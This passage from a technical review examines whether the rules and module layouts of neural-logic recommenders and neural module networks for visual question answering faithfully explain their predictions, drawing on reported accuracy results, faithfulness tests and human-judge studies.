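MANAS also samples its layouts when it makes recommendations, so the same history can produce different rules on different runs. To see how much this affects recommendation quality, Chen and colleagues drew 20 layouts for every history in the test. On beauty products, nDCG@10 ranged only from 0.2923 to 0.2954 across the draws. The standard deviation of the nDCG scores averaged about 0.0007 across the three datasets.

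They present this as a sign that the recommender performs consistently, which it is. But it is a problem for explanation, because if 20 rules do equally well, it is unclear why a shopper should accept the one shown as the reason for a recommendation.

The layout could still matter to individual shoppers, because these results are averages over thousands of people. The beauty dataset has 22,363 shoppers. Suppose that for 15% of them, the right product is in the top ten with half of the layouts and missing with the other half, while nothing changes for the rest. If each shopper's layout is an independent draw, gains and losses nearly cancel, and the overall hit ratio has a standard deviation of 0.0013, the same figure as in the paper. The results are therefore compatible with layouts that make a large difference to thousands of shoppers. They are also compatible with smaller changes spread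 over more people, and some of the variation may have nothing to do with layouts if the evaluation drew new random competitors each time.

The paper does not compare the recommendations that different layouts produce for the same shopper. If all 20 layouts led to the same recommendations, the choice of layout would not help explain them. If the recommendations differed, each layout might help explain its own list, but part of the explanation would be that the system drew that layout by chance. By the paper's timings, a layout and its predictions take about a millisecond, so running 20 for every beauty shopper would take under eight minutes.

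In MANAS's defence, the 20 layouts could be different ways of writing fewer rules, since each truth function has about 11 layouts on average. The paper doesn't report how many different functions the controller drew. Each layout also accurately records which modules ran and in what order, but a shopper who sees AND and NOT will assume they have their usual logical meanings.

Showing the most probable layout would at least make the explanation stable. Chen and colleagues tested a version of MANAS that always takes the most probable choice. Its nDCG@10 on beauty products was 0.2819, level with NANAS and below all 20 random draws. On groceries it scored 0.2674, below NANAS at 0.2731. They seem to have also trained this version without random sampling, so it isn't clear how the most probable layouts from the normal controller would perform.

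### What the rule could mean

Taken literally, MANAS's rules have the same problem as NCR's. The shopper has interacted with every item in the history, so any premise built from those items has a fixed value. The premise (¬e₁ ∧ e₃) ∨ e₂ is true, so the ranking depends only on eₖ. MANAS can also build false premises, such as ¬e₁ ∧ (e₂ ∨ e₃). A rule with a false premise is true for any candidate, so every product would tie. Exactly half of the 9,216 layouts for four items have a false premise.

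NCR's event vectors combine the user with the item, but MANAS uses the same vector eₖ for every shopper. If its vectors carried only truth values, all shoppers with a true premise would get the same ranking, and the rest would get none. So MANAS's vectors, too, must carry more than truth values.

A defender of MANAS could reply that the model isn't describing one shopper's world, in which all the facts are settled. It is scoring a general rule about shoppers, and Chen and colleagues describe NCR in a similar spirit, with each user's history contributing to a shared space of rules. This reply is better than it may look. Suppose 20 of 1,000 shoppers fit a premise, and 8 of those 20 bought item k while 2 bought item m. The rule "premise → k" fails only for the 12 who fit the premise but didn't buy k, so it is true of 988 shoppers. By the same count, "premise → m" is true of 982. Ranking candidates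 by how often the rule holds puts k first, and in general it gives the same order as ranking them by how often people who fit the premise buy them:

share of shoppers for whom the rule holds = 1 − P(premise) · (1 − P(k | premise))

This is a sensible way to recommend things. It also gives the trace a definite meaning, which somebody could check by counting the shoppers who fit the premise and seeing whether the model's scores match their purchases. But on this reading, a rule only justifies recommendations to people who fit its premise. Our example shopper has item 1, so the branch ¬e₁ ∧ e₃ doesn't apply to her, and she fits the premise only because of e₂. The explanation should then be "you bought item 2", even though the network has mixed all three items into q. With half of the possible layouts, she wouldn't fit the premise at all, so the rule wouldn't apply to her. Chen and colleagues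 don't report how often the trained controller chooses such layouts.

Either reading also needs modules that behave logically. MANAS passes the whole premise through NOT, but as in NCR, no penalty enforces De Morgan's laws, so ¬((¬e₁ ∧ e₃) ∨ e₂) may not give the same result as (e₁ ∨ ¬e₃) ∧ ¬e₂. The penalties for breaking other logical laws have a weight of only 0.00001, compared with the 0.1 that gave the best recommendations in NCR, though the two weights aren't strictly comparable. The MANAS paper doesn't report results without the penalties or measure how well the trained modules follow these laws.

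### Experiments that would test the claim

The most direct test of the layouts would be to run one shopper's history through another shopper's layout. Li, Shang and Luo did a similar swap with the controllers of two language models. It would be easier in MANAS, which stores each layout by position (for example, "AND of the first and second items"), so nothing would need retraining. Comparing MANAS with NANAS can't replace this test, because NANAS is trained separately, and MANAS might have learned better modules simply from seeing more varied layouts in training.

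Running the trained modules with layouts drawn at random from the 9,216 would show how much the controller contributes overall. If nDCG@10 on beauty products stayed near 0.2933, the controller's choices would hardly matter. A large drop would show that the choices matter, but not that they matter because of the logic the layouts express, since the choice of layout can also encode other information about the input.

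The logical laws are easy to check because the search space contains many pairs of equivalent layouts. An experimenter could run both layouts in a pair on the same history and compare the rankings. If (¬e₁ ∧ e₃) ∨ e₂ and ¬(e₁ ∨ ¬e₃) ∨ e₂ led to different products, the symbols wouldn't have their usual meaning.

Testing whether the rules help anybody would take a separate experiment. One group of people could see a shopper's four items by name, and another group could see the same items with the layout. Both groups would then predict which of two products MANAS ranks higher. The first group matters because people can probably guess a good deal from the items alone.

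### What related recommenders have tested

Researchers have run some tests of this sort on other recommenders that use logic. A year before MANAS, *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning* (Zhu, Xian and colleagues, 2021) presented LOGER, which works on a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking users, products and their features. Yongfeng Zhang co-authored both papers. LOGER learns how important various rules are for each user, where a rule is a chain of relations that leads from the user to a product. A separate LSTM then generates paths through the graph that follow the user's most important rules, and these paths serve as explanations.

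Zhu and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's decision process and is consistent with the user's past behaviour, but their measure covers only the second part. For each of 50 users, they compared the mix of rules in 20 explanation paths with the mix in about 1,000 paths from the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On phones, LOGER scored 0.47, against 0.53 and 0.56 for two competing systems. They also asked 20 people to rank the three systems by how well their paths matched a user's history, and LOGER had the best average rank, 1.52.

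These results show that LOGER's explanations fit users' past behavior, but not that they fit what the model did. A recommender could choose products at random and still score perfectly if a separate program printed paths typical of each user's history.

In *Counterfactual Collaborative Reasoning* (2023), Ji, Tan and colleagues came closer to a real test of faithfulness because they changed the input and observed the output. Their system, CCR, starts with a trained NCR model and looks for the smallest set of past likes and dislikes that, if reversed, would lower the score of a recommended product. It then gives those items as the explanation. In their example, the system recommends an iPad case because the user liked an iPad. If the user had disliked the iPad, the system would have recommended a camera lens.

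They then measured two things. The probability of necessity is the share of explanations for which reversing the named items removes the product from the recommendations. The probability of sufficiency is the share for which the product stays when the named items keep their ratings and all the others are reversed. For the single top recommendation, the results were:

| Dataset | Necessity | Sufficiency |
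|---|---|---|
| ML-100k films | 42.1% | 60.3% |
| Amazon movies | 50.1% | 64.7% |
| Amazon electronics | 45.8% | 74.8% |

So in at least half of the cases, the product kept first place even after every rating that supposedly explained it was reversed. CCR did best on a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency, but on necessity alone, a similar search applied to STAMP, an attention network without logical modules, did better on all three datasets (53.2%, 58.6% and 59.6%). That comparison isn't quite fair, since the search on STAMP removed items instead of reversing their ratings.

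CCR's explanations are lists of items with no AND or OR, and Ji and colleagues found them with a separate search after training, as one would for a black box. Their experiment shows that researchers can test an explanation of a logical recommender by intervention, but it does not test the logical structure itself.

More recent systems try to give the rules a firmer meaning. *Neural Recommendation Reasoning with Logic Rules* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Recolor, an add-on for existing neural recommenders that explicitly estimates how valid each rule is. This is close to the check needed if MANAS's rules are read as general rules. The paper also reports user studies. A valid rule can still differ from the model's actual grounds for a recommendation, so faithfulness needs a separate test. The work in progress *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (2025)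 instead learns fuzzy rules over statements that people have defined in advance, so at least the parts of a rule have a readable meaning.

In *Modeling Endogenous Logic*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), who are a different team from the one behind MANAS, dispute that a learned controller adds transparency. Their system, CNRE, uses a fixed rule to choose one of three paths based on what a shopper has done with a product. A purchase leads to a direct path, a combination such as viewing the product and putting it in the cart leads to an AND path, and a single action such as viewing leads to an OR path. Chen and colleagues argue that the process would stop being explainable if another black-box model learned to choose the path, as the LSTM in MANAS does.

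The choice of path is transparent, since anyone can predict it from the shopper's actions. It is less clear that the AND path computes a logical AND. CNRE's AND and OR are two small networks of identical form with separate parameters, and the training objective contains no logical penalties. The two networks also receive different information about similar products, so their names describe when the system uses them more than what they compute.

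Chen, Cao and colleagues compared CNRE with FENCR, a 2024 system that builds rules from product and user attributes and adds learned vectors for those attributes. CNRE was more accurate on two datasets, and FENCR could not run on the third because it had no attributes. The researchers also compared the two systems' computing requirements, but not how faithful or useful their explanations were.

The evidence for CNRE's own explanations comes mainly from two cases where a shopper's actions were changed. In the first, removing "cart" from "view and cart" switched the system from the AND path to the OR path. The paper treats this as strong support for the explanation's causal consistency, but the fixed rule guarantees the switch whatever the two networks compute. In the second, adding "view" to "cart" lowered the recommendation score from 0.662 to 0.595, although the shopper had shown more interest.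 The paper attributes the drop to context-sensitive reasoning, but the recommended product also changed, so the two scores are for different items. The paper describes a large user study as infeasible for this work and includes one in its future plans.

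## Neural module networks for questions about images, and what people could learn from them

MANAS and related models pass vectors of 64 numbers between modules, and nobody can tell what such a vector means by looking at it. Neural module networks that answer questions about images mostly pass attention maps, which divide the image into a grid and give each cell a number that is high where the module has marked something. Anyone looking at the output of a *find[dog]* module can see whether it marked the dog. These networks are therefore better suited to testing whether modular structure helps people, and researchers have tested two of them with human judges.

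### From a parsed question to a network

The 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues builds its layouts with fixed rules. For "What color is the truck?", a parser first finds the grammatical relations between the words. The system then keeps the words connected to the question word and drops "is" and "the", which leaves color(truck). Each innermost word becomes a module that marks regions of the picture in an attention map, and the outermost word becomes one that gives the answer. Any words in between become modules that shift or combine attention maps. The layout for this question is classify[color](attend[truck]).

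The system has five types of module:

| Module | Input | Output | What the name promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend[truck] | picture | map | marks the trucks |
| re-attend[above] | map | map | shifts the marked region upward |
| combine[and] | two maps | map | keeps what both maps mark |
| classify[color] | picture and map | answer | names the color of the marked region |
| measure[is] | map | answer | checks whether anything is marked |

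Slides from Princeton call the same five types find, transform, combine, describe and measure, which is closer to the names in later papers.

The parser was a weak point. It turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), which leaves out the work day. The resulting layout is readable but represents a different question from the one asked.

On SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about small pictures of colored shapes, the system got 90.6% right. A network without modules got 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer would have got 63.0%. Andreas and colleagues then removed the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training data, and the system still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly. Since the modules work in longer layouts than any they were trained in, they must be doing something fairly reusable. The evidence for what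 each module does is weaker, because it consists only of example pictures in which the maps look right.

### Learning the layout from experts

The 2016 version could only choose among three to ten layouts derived from the parser's output, as Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to Reason*. Their own system, N2NMN, needs no parser once it is trained. One recurrent network reads the question, and a second generates the layout one module at a time. For each module, the second network also weights the question's words, and the weighted average of the word vectors determines what the module looks for. "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" becomes count(relocate(find())), where find should get "matte ball" and relocate should get "size". Questions that compare two things end in a module such as *more*, *less* or *compare*, which takes two attention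 maps as input.

As in MANAS, training the controller requires reinforcement learning. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) explains that this is hard because the controller has to pick the right modules before they do anything meaningful, and the modules have to learn from layouts that may not match the question.

Both teams avoided this problem by using expert layouts. They used CLEVR, a large set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, balls and cylinders, whose questions come with programs listing the steps to the answer. Hu and colleagues converted these programs into layouts with hand-written rules, trained the controller to imitate them, and then let it explore. The final system answered 83.7% of CLEVR questions correctly. Without expert layouts, it answered 69.0% correctly, about the same as an attention network without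 modules (68.5%). On yes/no questions about whether two objects share a size, color, material or shape, the version trained without expert layouts scored between 48.6% and 53.9%, roughly what guessing would give. With expert layouts and exploration, those scores rose to between 82.8% and 92.6%.

Johnson and colleagues found that their system needed only a small share of the training programs to score almost as well as it did with all 700,000. It scored 96.9% with the full set, 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. But the controller learned biases from its training examples. After training on short questions only, the system answered 55.3% of long ones correctly, against 64.3% for a network without modules. In one example, the question was whether there were more matte blocks in one place than red rubber spheres in another, but the controller's layout compared the blocks with some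 red cylinders instead. A person who reads this layout can see why the answer was wrong.

Exploration can also change the purpose of a step. In one N2NMN example, exploration added a *filter* module that cleared stray attention from the empty background before a comparison. In another, the *find* module for a metallic red thing also gave weight to the word "right", which belonged to the next step. Hu and colleagues suggest that this helped the module search the left half of the picture, since the next module would look to the right of whatever it found. That would be a sensible shortcut, but a person reading *find[metallic red thing]* wouldn't expect it. Hu and colleagues say they place no restriction on what a module learns to do.

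The modules in Johnson and colleagues' system are even harder to interpret, because they pass 128 feature maps to each other instead of one attention map. The team used gradients to show which parts of the picture the answer scores were most sensitive to. Swapping one module for another, such as *left* for *right*, changed both the highlighted region and the answer. They concluded that the modules perform their intended functions.

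Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found that a gradient picture of an intermediate step can change even when the step's computation doesn't. This happened when they switched the last module from identifying color to identifying size. In their system, TbD-net, the modules that locate things pass only attention maps, and AND and OR are fixed formulas (the minimum and maximum of two maps). TbD-net reached 99.1% accuracy on CLEVR after training on the correct programs. Mascharka and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the objects, but didn't test whether the maps helped people.

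### Stack-NMN: running every module at once

Stack-NMN, the 2018 system of Hu and colleagues, was designed to do without expert layouts. Its main idea is to replace the choice of one module with a weighted average over all of them, so that ordinary gradient training works from start to finish. The accuracies on CLEVR suggest that this succeeded:

| System | With expert layouts | Without |
|---|---|---|
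| N2NMN | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 96.9% | training does not converge |
| TbD-net | 99.1% | not supported |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Expert layouts made almost no difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs (64.0% with them and 64.1% without). Hu and colleagues note that these questions depend more on recognizing things than on combining steps.

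The system runs for a fixed number of steps. At step t, the controller combines the question vector q with the previous step's text vector cₜ₋₁ and produces a weight for each of nine modules:

u = W₂[W₁⁽ᵗ⁾q + b₁ ; cₜ₋₁] + b₂

w⁽ᵗ⁾ = softmax(MLP(u))

Here W₁⁽ᵗ⁾, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned parameters, and MLP is a small neural network. The nine weights add up to 1. The controller also weights the question's words to produce cₜ, which specifies what the modules look for.

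The modules exchange attention maps through a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. A module can put a map on top (push) or take the top one off (pop). The stack has slots A₁, …, A_L and a pointer p, a list of L numbers that is 1 at the top slot and 0 elsewhere. To push a map z, the system moves the pointer up one slot and updates every slot i:

Aᵢ := Aᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) + z · pᵢ

To pop, it reads z = Σᵢ Aᵢ · pᵢ and moves the pointer down. These operations use only multiplication and addition, so they still work if the pointer is partly on one slot and partly on another.

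At every step, all nine modules run on the current stack, and each produces its own updated version. The system then averages the nine versions:

A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σₘ wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ · Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾

p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = softmax(Σₘ wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ · pₘ⁽ᵗ⁾)

The softmax is meant to keep the pointer close to a single slot. Two of the modules, Answer and Compare, produce scores for the possible answers instead of maps. The system weights these scores, adds them up over all steps, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

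Hu and colleagues give the layout for "How many objects are right of the blue object?" as Answer['how many'](Transform['right'](Find['blue']())). Suppose the picture has a blue cube on the left, a red ball in the middle and a green ball on the right, and write each map as three numbers, one per object. The stack starts with a uniform map in slot 1. If the controller puts all its weight on one module at a time, this happens:

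| Step | Module | Main word | What the module does | Map in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | blue | pushes a map of the blue cube | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Transform | right | pops that map and pushes a new one | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Answer | how many | pops the map and gives "2" the top score | none needed |

For any steps left over, the controller can choose NoOp, a module that does nothing.

Now suppose that in step 2 the controller gives Transform a weight of 0.6 and NoOp 0.4. NoOp leaves the map of the blue cube where it is, so the average in slot 2 is

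0.6 · (0, 1, 1) + 0.4 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.4, 0.6, 0.6)

The Answer module now receives a map that marks the blue cube two-thirds as strongly as the balls, and may answer 2 or 3. No single module produced this map. Hu and colleagues' diagrams show only the module with the highest weight at each step, so a reader would still see the sequence Find, Transform, Answer.

### What the soft layout leaves out

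Stack-NMN runs all nine modules at every step, so it performs the same operations for every question and only the weights vary. Strictly speaking, its architecture adapts to the input only when somebody rounds the highest weight to 1 and the others to 0. The readable layout describes this rounded network, which may differ from the one that gave the answer.

The two are usually close. Hu and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is 0 when one module has all the weight and 0.69 when two modules share it equally. Without expert layouts, the average was 0.082. They interpret this as more than 98% of the weight being on one module, which is right if all steps are alike. But the average would be about the same if one step in eight split the weight evenly between two modules and the rest put it all on one. Any layout with several steps would then have a good chance of including one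 that the diagram shows incorrectly.

Hu and colleagues also ran the rounded network. Its accuracy on CLEVR was 90.0%, compared with 93.0% for the soft version, so rounding changed the answer to at least 3% of the questions. They reasonably conclude that the model behaves much like earlier modular networks. But the soft version gets only 7% of questions wrong, so changing 3% of the answers is not negligible for anyone who wants to use layouts to understand errors. With expert layouts, rounding lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8%. This is puzzling because those weights already put, on average, more than 99.99% on one module, and Hu and colleagues don't explain it.

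The diagram also differs from the computation in a way that rounding the weights wouldn't fix. The text vector cₜ is built from the outputs of a recurrent network that processes the whole question in both directions, so the vector for "blue" can also carry information about "right" and "how many". A Find module shown with the word "blue" may therefore be receiving much of the question. Hu and colleagues don't test how much of this extra information the modules use.

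### Does training find the right layout?

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether training finds the right layout by itself, as high accuracy without expert layouts might suggest. It used a task for which the right layout was known. The pictures contain five scattered letters and digits, and the questions have the form "Is there an A left of a B?" The network has three modules. In the tree layout, one module receives A, another receives B, and the third receives "left of" and combines the outputs of the other two. In the chain layout, each module feeds the next.

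In the hardest version, training pairs each first object with only one second object, and the test uses all the other pairs. The tree layout solved this almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC and FiLM, two networks without this modular structure, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%. But the chain had little difficulty when training covered every pair. So a network whose layout doesn't fit the task can still be accurate on familiar kinds of questions.

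Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose. The network's answer was an average of the tree's answer and the chain's, weighted by a learned probability p(tree). They tried two module designs, called Residual and Find, and three starting probabilities, with five runs each. On the hardest version, the results were:

| Module design | p(tree) at the start | p(tree) after training | Test errors |
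|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The starting probability mattered most. Networks that started with a 0.1 probability of using the tree layout stayed with the chain, even though they would have done far better on the test with the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that 0.1 is a high starting probability, because harder tasks have vastly more possible layouts.

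The second row is the most relevant to transparency because those networks got more than 98% of the answers right without ever settling on a layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues ran the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The average of the two was right because the tree's predictions were confident and the chain's were close to random. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that the networks put 44% of the weight on a layout that hardly worked.

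In another experiment, they fixed the tree and let training decide which words each module would read. On the hardest version, the networks had an average error rate of 27.2%. When each object appeared with two partners in training instead of one, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect. In typical successful runs, the two object modules focused on different objects, but both also gave a lot of weight to the relation word, much as N2NMN's *find* module did with "right".

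These numbers don't apply directly to Stack-NMN because its design is different. But a good score is least informative about the layout when the test uses the same kinds of questions as the training, as Stack-NMN's CLEVR test did.

### What people made of the traces

Hu and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had called modular networks interpretable without asking people. They compared Stack-NMN with MAC. MAC also works in steps and has attention over the words and the picture, but it uses the same general-purpose unit at every step. MAC was more accurate on CLEVR, at 98.9%.

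The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first test, they saw the question, the model's steps and its answer, and rated how clear the steps were, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). This test used 200 examples for each model. In the second, the forward-prediction test, they judged from the steps alone whether the model had answered correctly. This test used 100 successes and 100 failures for each model.

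| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Successes and failures identified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% |

The paper doesn't give the number of workers. The intervals match what 200 independent judgments per model would produce, so each example probably counted once.

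People clearly found Stack-NMN's steps easier to follow. The gap of about 0.9 points is large on a four-point scale, but it may not be entirely due to the modular computation. Stack-NMN's diagrams name the module used at each step, which MAC's diagrams can't do. MAC also always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN took on average. A fairer comparison would have included Stack-NMN diagrams without the module names, or with the names shuffled.

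The results of the prediction test are much weaker. Only the version without expert layouts did clearly better than chance, and its advantage over MAC was 12 judgments out of 200 (125 correct against 113). That difference could easily be luck, since its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. The two models also failed on different questions. MAC fails on about 1% of CLEVR questions and this version of Stack-NMN on 7%, so MAC's failures may be harder to spot.

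Even 62.5% would be of limited use in practice. If people were equally good at recognizing successes and failures, and the model were right 93% of the time, as Stack-NMN was, only about one in nine of the answers they flagged as wrong would actually be wrong. But the result isn't trivial, because *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that existing explanations of a visual question-answering model gave people no such help.

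People were worst at predicting the version with the clearest steps. Hu and colleagues suspect that expert layouts teach the controller to produce layouts that look intuitive but may not reflect how the network solves the problem. Such a layout would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The difference between the two versions (54.5% against 62.5%) is again small enough to be chance, so this remains a conjecture.

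Neither test measured whether the modules did what their names describe. A worker who saw Find['blue'] next to a map of the blue cube would reasonably call the step clear, even if the map also affected the answer in other ways. A worker could also spot a failure from a map that missed the cube without learning how the later modules used that map.

### A second study, on photographs

Kim, Tapaswi and Fidler (2018), in *Visual Reasoning by Progressive Module Networks*, ran a larger study with real photographs. Each module in PMN, their system, handles a whole task, such as recognizing objects, detecting relationships, counting or writing captions. They trained the modules one after another on labelled data, from simple tasks to complex ones. The modules' names are therefore a more reliable guide to what they do than in a network trained only on final answers, although the modules still make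 many mistakes. The counting module, for example, was right 50.0% of the time before Kim and colleagues trained it further. To answer a question, PMN runs a fixed list of modules and weights their outputs, so its layout is soft as well.

Kim and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers grade the explanations for each of 1,600 questions from 0 (very bad) to 4 (very good), as a teacher would mark an exam. For PMN, the workers read a few sentences that a fixed rule generated from the modules with the most weight, for example that the model first looks at one box, then at another, and finds the object "tree" useful. For the comparison model, an attention network, they saw only the box it attended to and its answer.

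| Who answered correctly | Questions | PMN's rating | Comparison model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 715 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| PMN only | 162 | 2.78 | 1.40 |
| Comparison model only | 139 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
| Neither | 584 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| All questions | 1,600 | 2.54 | 2.24 |

The paper lists the middle three question counts in a different order (584, 162 and 139). This seems to be a mistake, because that order would give overall ratings of 2.76 and 2.18, while the order in the table gives exactly the published averages.

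When both models were right or both were wrong, PMN's explanations scored almost 0.3 points higher. This modest advantage may come partly from reading sentences instead of looking at a box. The workers seem to have mostly graded the answers rather than the explanations. PMN's rating fell by more than a point when its answer was wrong, and Kim and colleagues note that wrong answers tended to get low scores regardless of the explanation. The study did not include a prediction test, so it measures how good the explanations looked to the workers.

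The sentences describe which modules got the most weight, and a separate experiment tested how much that weighting affects accuracy. When Kim and colleagues gave every module the same weight, accuracy was 63.65%, compared with 64.68% for the full system and 62.05% for a version without the task modules. About 60% of the accuracy gain from the task modules therefore remained when the system no longer chose among them.

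## An audit of whether modules do what their names say

The judges who rated Stack-NMN and PMN saw maps, boxes and sentences, but neither study checked those outputs against what the modules should have produced. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues made this check for two module networks, one that checks sentences about photographs and one that answers questions about written passages. They worked out the correct output of every step by hand for 536 photograph examples and 215 passage examples. This is probably still the most direct test of whether modules do what their names say.

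### How the audit scored a step

The photographs come from NLVR2, a dataset in which each example has two photographs and a sentence that is true or false of them. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and a module such as *find[dogs]* then gives each box a probability of containing a dog.

Experts drew boxes around the objects that each step should select. A proposed box fits a drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together, and a module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of the selected boxes that fit a drawn box. Recall is the share of the drawn boxes that the module found. The two combine into a single score:

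F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and *find[dogs]* selects four boxes, one around a dog and three around the sofa. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no box that fitted the object.

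The written passages come from DROP, a set of questions about football games and historical events. Here a module spreads its attention over the words of the passage, and the attention adds up to 1. The annotators marked the stretches of text, or spans, that each step should pick out, and the score is a form of cross-entropy:

I = −Σᵢ ln(attention on span i)

Lower scores are better. If a passage describes two touchdown runs and *find[touchdown run]* puts half of its attention on each, the score is 1.39. If it puts 0.98 on one run and 0.01 on the other, the score is 4.63. Even a perfect module can't score zero when there are several spans, because it has to divide its attention among them, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing versions of a network.

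For both datasets, the audit supplied the correct layout, which the paper calls the gold program, so that a *find* module wouldn't score badly just because the parser had given it the wrong thing to look for. The NLVR2 network was also trained with gold programs and the words each module should read, so any failures there come from the modules, not the controller. The gold programs weren't perfect, though. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue extended, the program finds the brown dog twice.

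### All the dogs are black

The paper's main example is the sentence "All the dogs are black", with the layout equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))). The picture shows two dogs, only one of them black, so the sentence is false. The right-hand column shows what would happen if *find* did the work of *filter* and every other module did its own job:

| Step | Modules as named | *find* selects only black dogs |
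|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | both dogs | the black dog |
| filter[black] | the black dog | the black dog |
| the two counts | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| equal | false | true |

The real network's *find* missed one of the dogs, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to a merger of this kind. That mistake alone should have produced the wrong answer, but the network correctly answered "false", so at least one later step must also have failed to do what its name says. Subramanian and colleagues note that the output of *filter* was wrong too. Checking only the answer would not have revealed these errors.

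Training on final answers often can't correct such a merger because in many sentences it doesn't change the answer. For "There are two black dogs", the count is the same whether *find* or *filter* drops a brown dog. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) makes the more general point that several intermediate meanings can fit the same final outputs, so a network usually needs labels at the intermediate step to learn the intended one.

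### The results on photographs

Subramanian and colleagues built their modules on top of LXMERT, a network that encodes a sentence and a picture together, and compared them with LXMERT alone. The versions differ in how they count, in whether a module sees only its own words, and in whether *find* and *filter* had extra training with labelled boxes. The last column uses a more lenient measure of precision, which penalizes a selected box only if it doesn't touch any correct box.

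| Version | Accuracy | F1 of the steps | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | none | none |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Graph counter, own words only | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Graph counter, labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Graph counter, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Highest possible | none | 0.89 | 0.89 |

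With the flexible counter, the network was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its steps were close to meaningless. Only about 7% of the boxes its modules selected matched a correct one, with all examples pooled rather than averaged. The best combination raised that share to 34% but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

That is a large improvement with a modest drawback, but 0.47 is still about half the highest possible score. Judging by the lenient column, the strict scores seem somewhat harsh, since many of the "wrong" boxes overlap the right object. The exact numbers depend heavily on such scoring choices, but the best combination beats the flexible counter under all three alternative scoring methods in the paper.

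Scores also varied with the object. *Find[dogs]* averaged 0.71, and dogs are common in NLVR2. *Find* scored 0.29 for a barbell and 0.05 for a safety pin, which is rare in the dataset. The *relocate* module, which moves from one object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, scored lower in the best combination (0.21) than with the flexible counter (0.27), although pooling the examples reverses that order. The objects it should select are hard to box because they are small, covering 7% of the picture on average, compared with 19% for *find*. A single average for the network therefore hides that a trace may be fairly reliable for dogs and useless for safety pins.

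### Why the modules went wrong

The flexible counter could do the other modules' work, as *exist* does in the bypass model of the red cube example. It multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through a small neural network.

The plain sum, at the other extreme, only adds up the boxes' probabilities, so training can correct a total that is too high only by changing the modules that produced the probabilities. But a sum counts an object twice when two boxes overlap on it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that may not exist. The graph counter is a compromise that uses fewer than 300 parameters to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, with no access to the visual features. It recovered some of the lost accuracy with no change in the strict F1.

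Another cause is leakage through the word vectors, which is possible in LXMERT as it is in Stack-NMN. In a sentence about a red car, the vector that *find[car]* receives may also carry information about "red". In one case *find[llamas]* selected none of the llamas in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that it was in effect searching for *eating* llamas, and none of the llamas were eating. They blanked out all the words not assigned to a module before LXMERT encoded the sentence, and the module then found the llamas. This change raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, perhaps because some of the leaked context was useful.

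Intermediate supervision helped more than any other change made on top of the graph counter. The team first trained *find* and *filter* on simple questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", with labels for the boxes each module should select. F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.36, and accuracy stayed the same. Combining the labels with the blanked-out words raised F1 by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains.

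The text network showed similar problems. It had to produce its own layouts when answering questions, and the versions below differ in whether it saw example layouts in training:

| Version | Answer F1 | Score of the steps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example layouts, with *extract-answer* | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example layouts, without *extract-answer* | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example layouts only | 65.3 | 11.2 |
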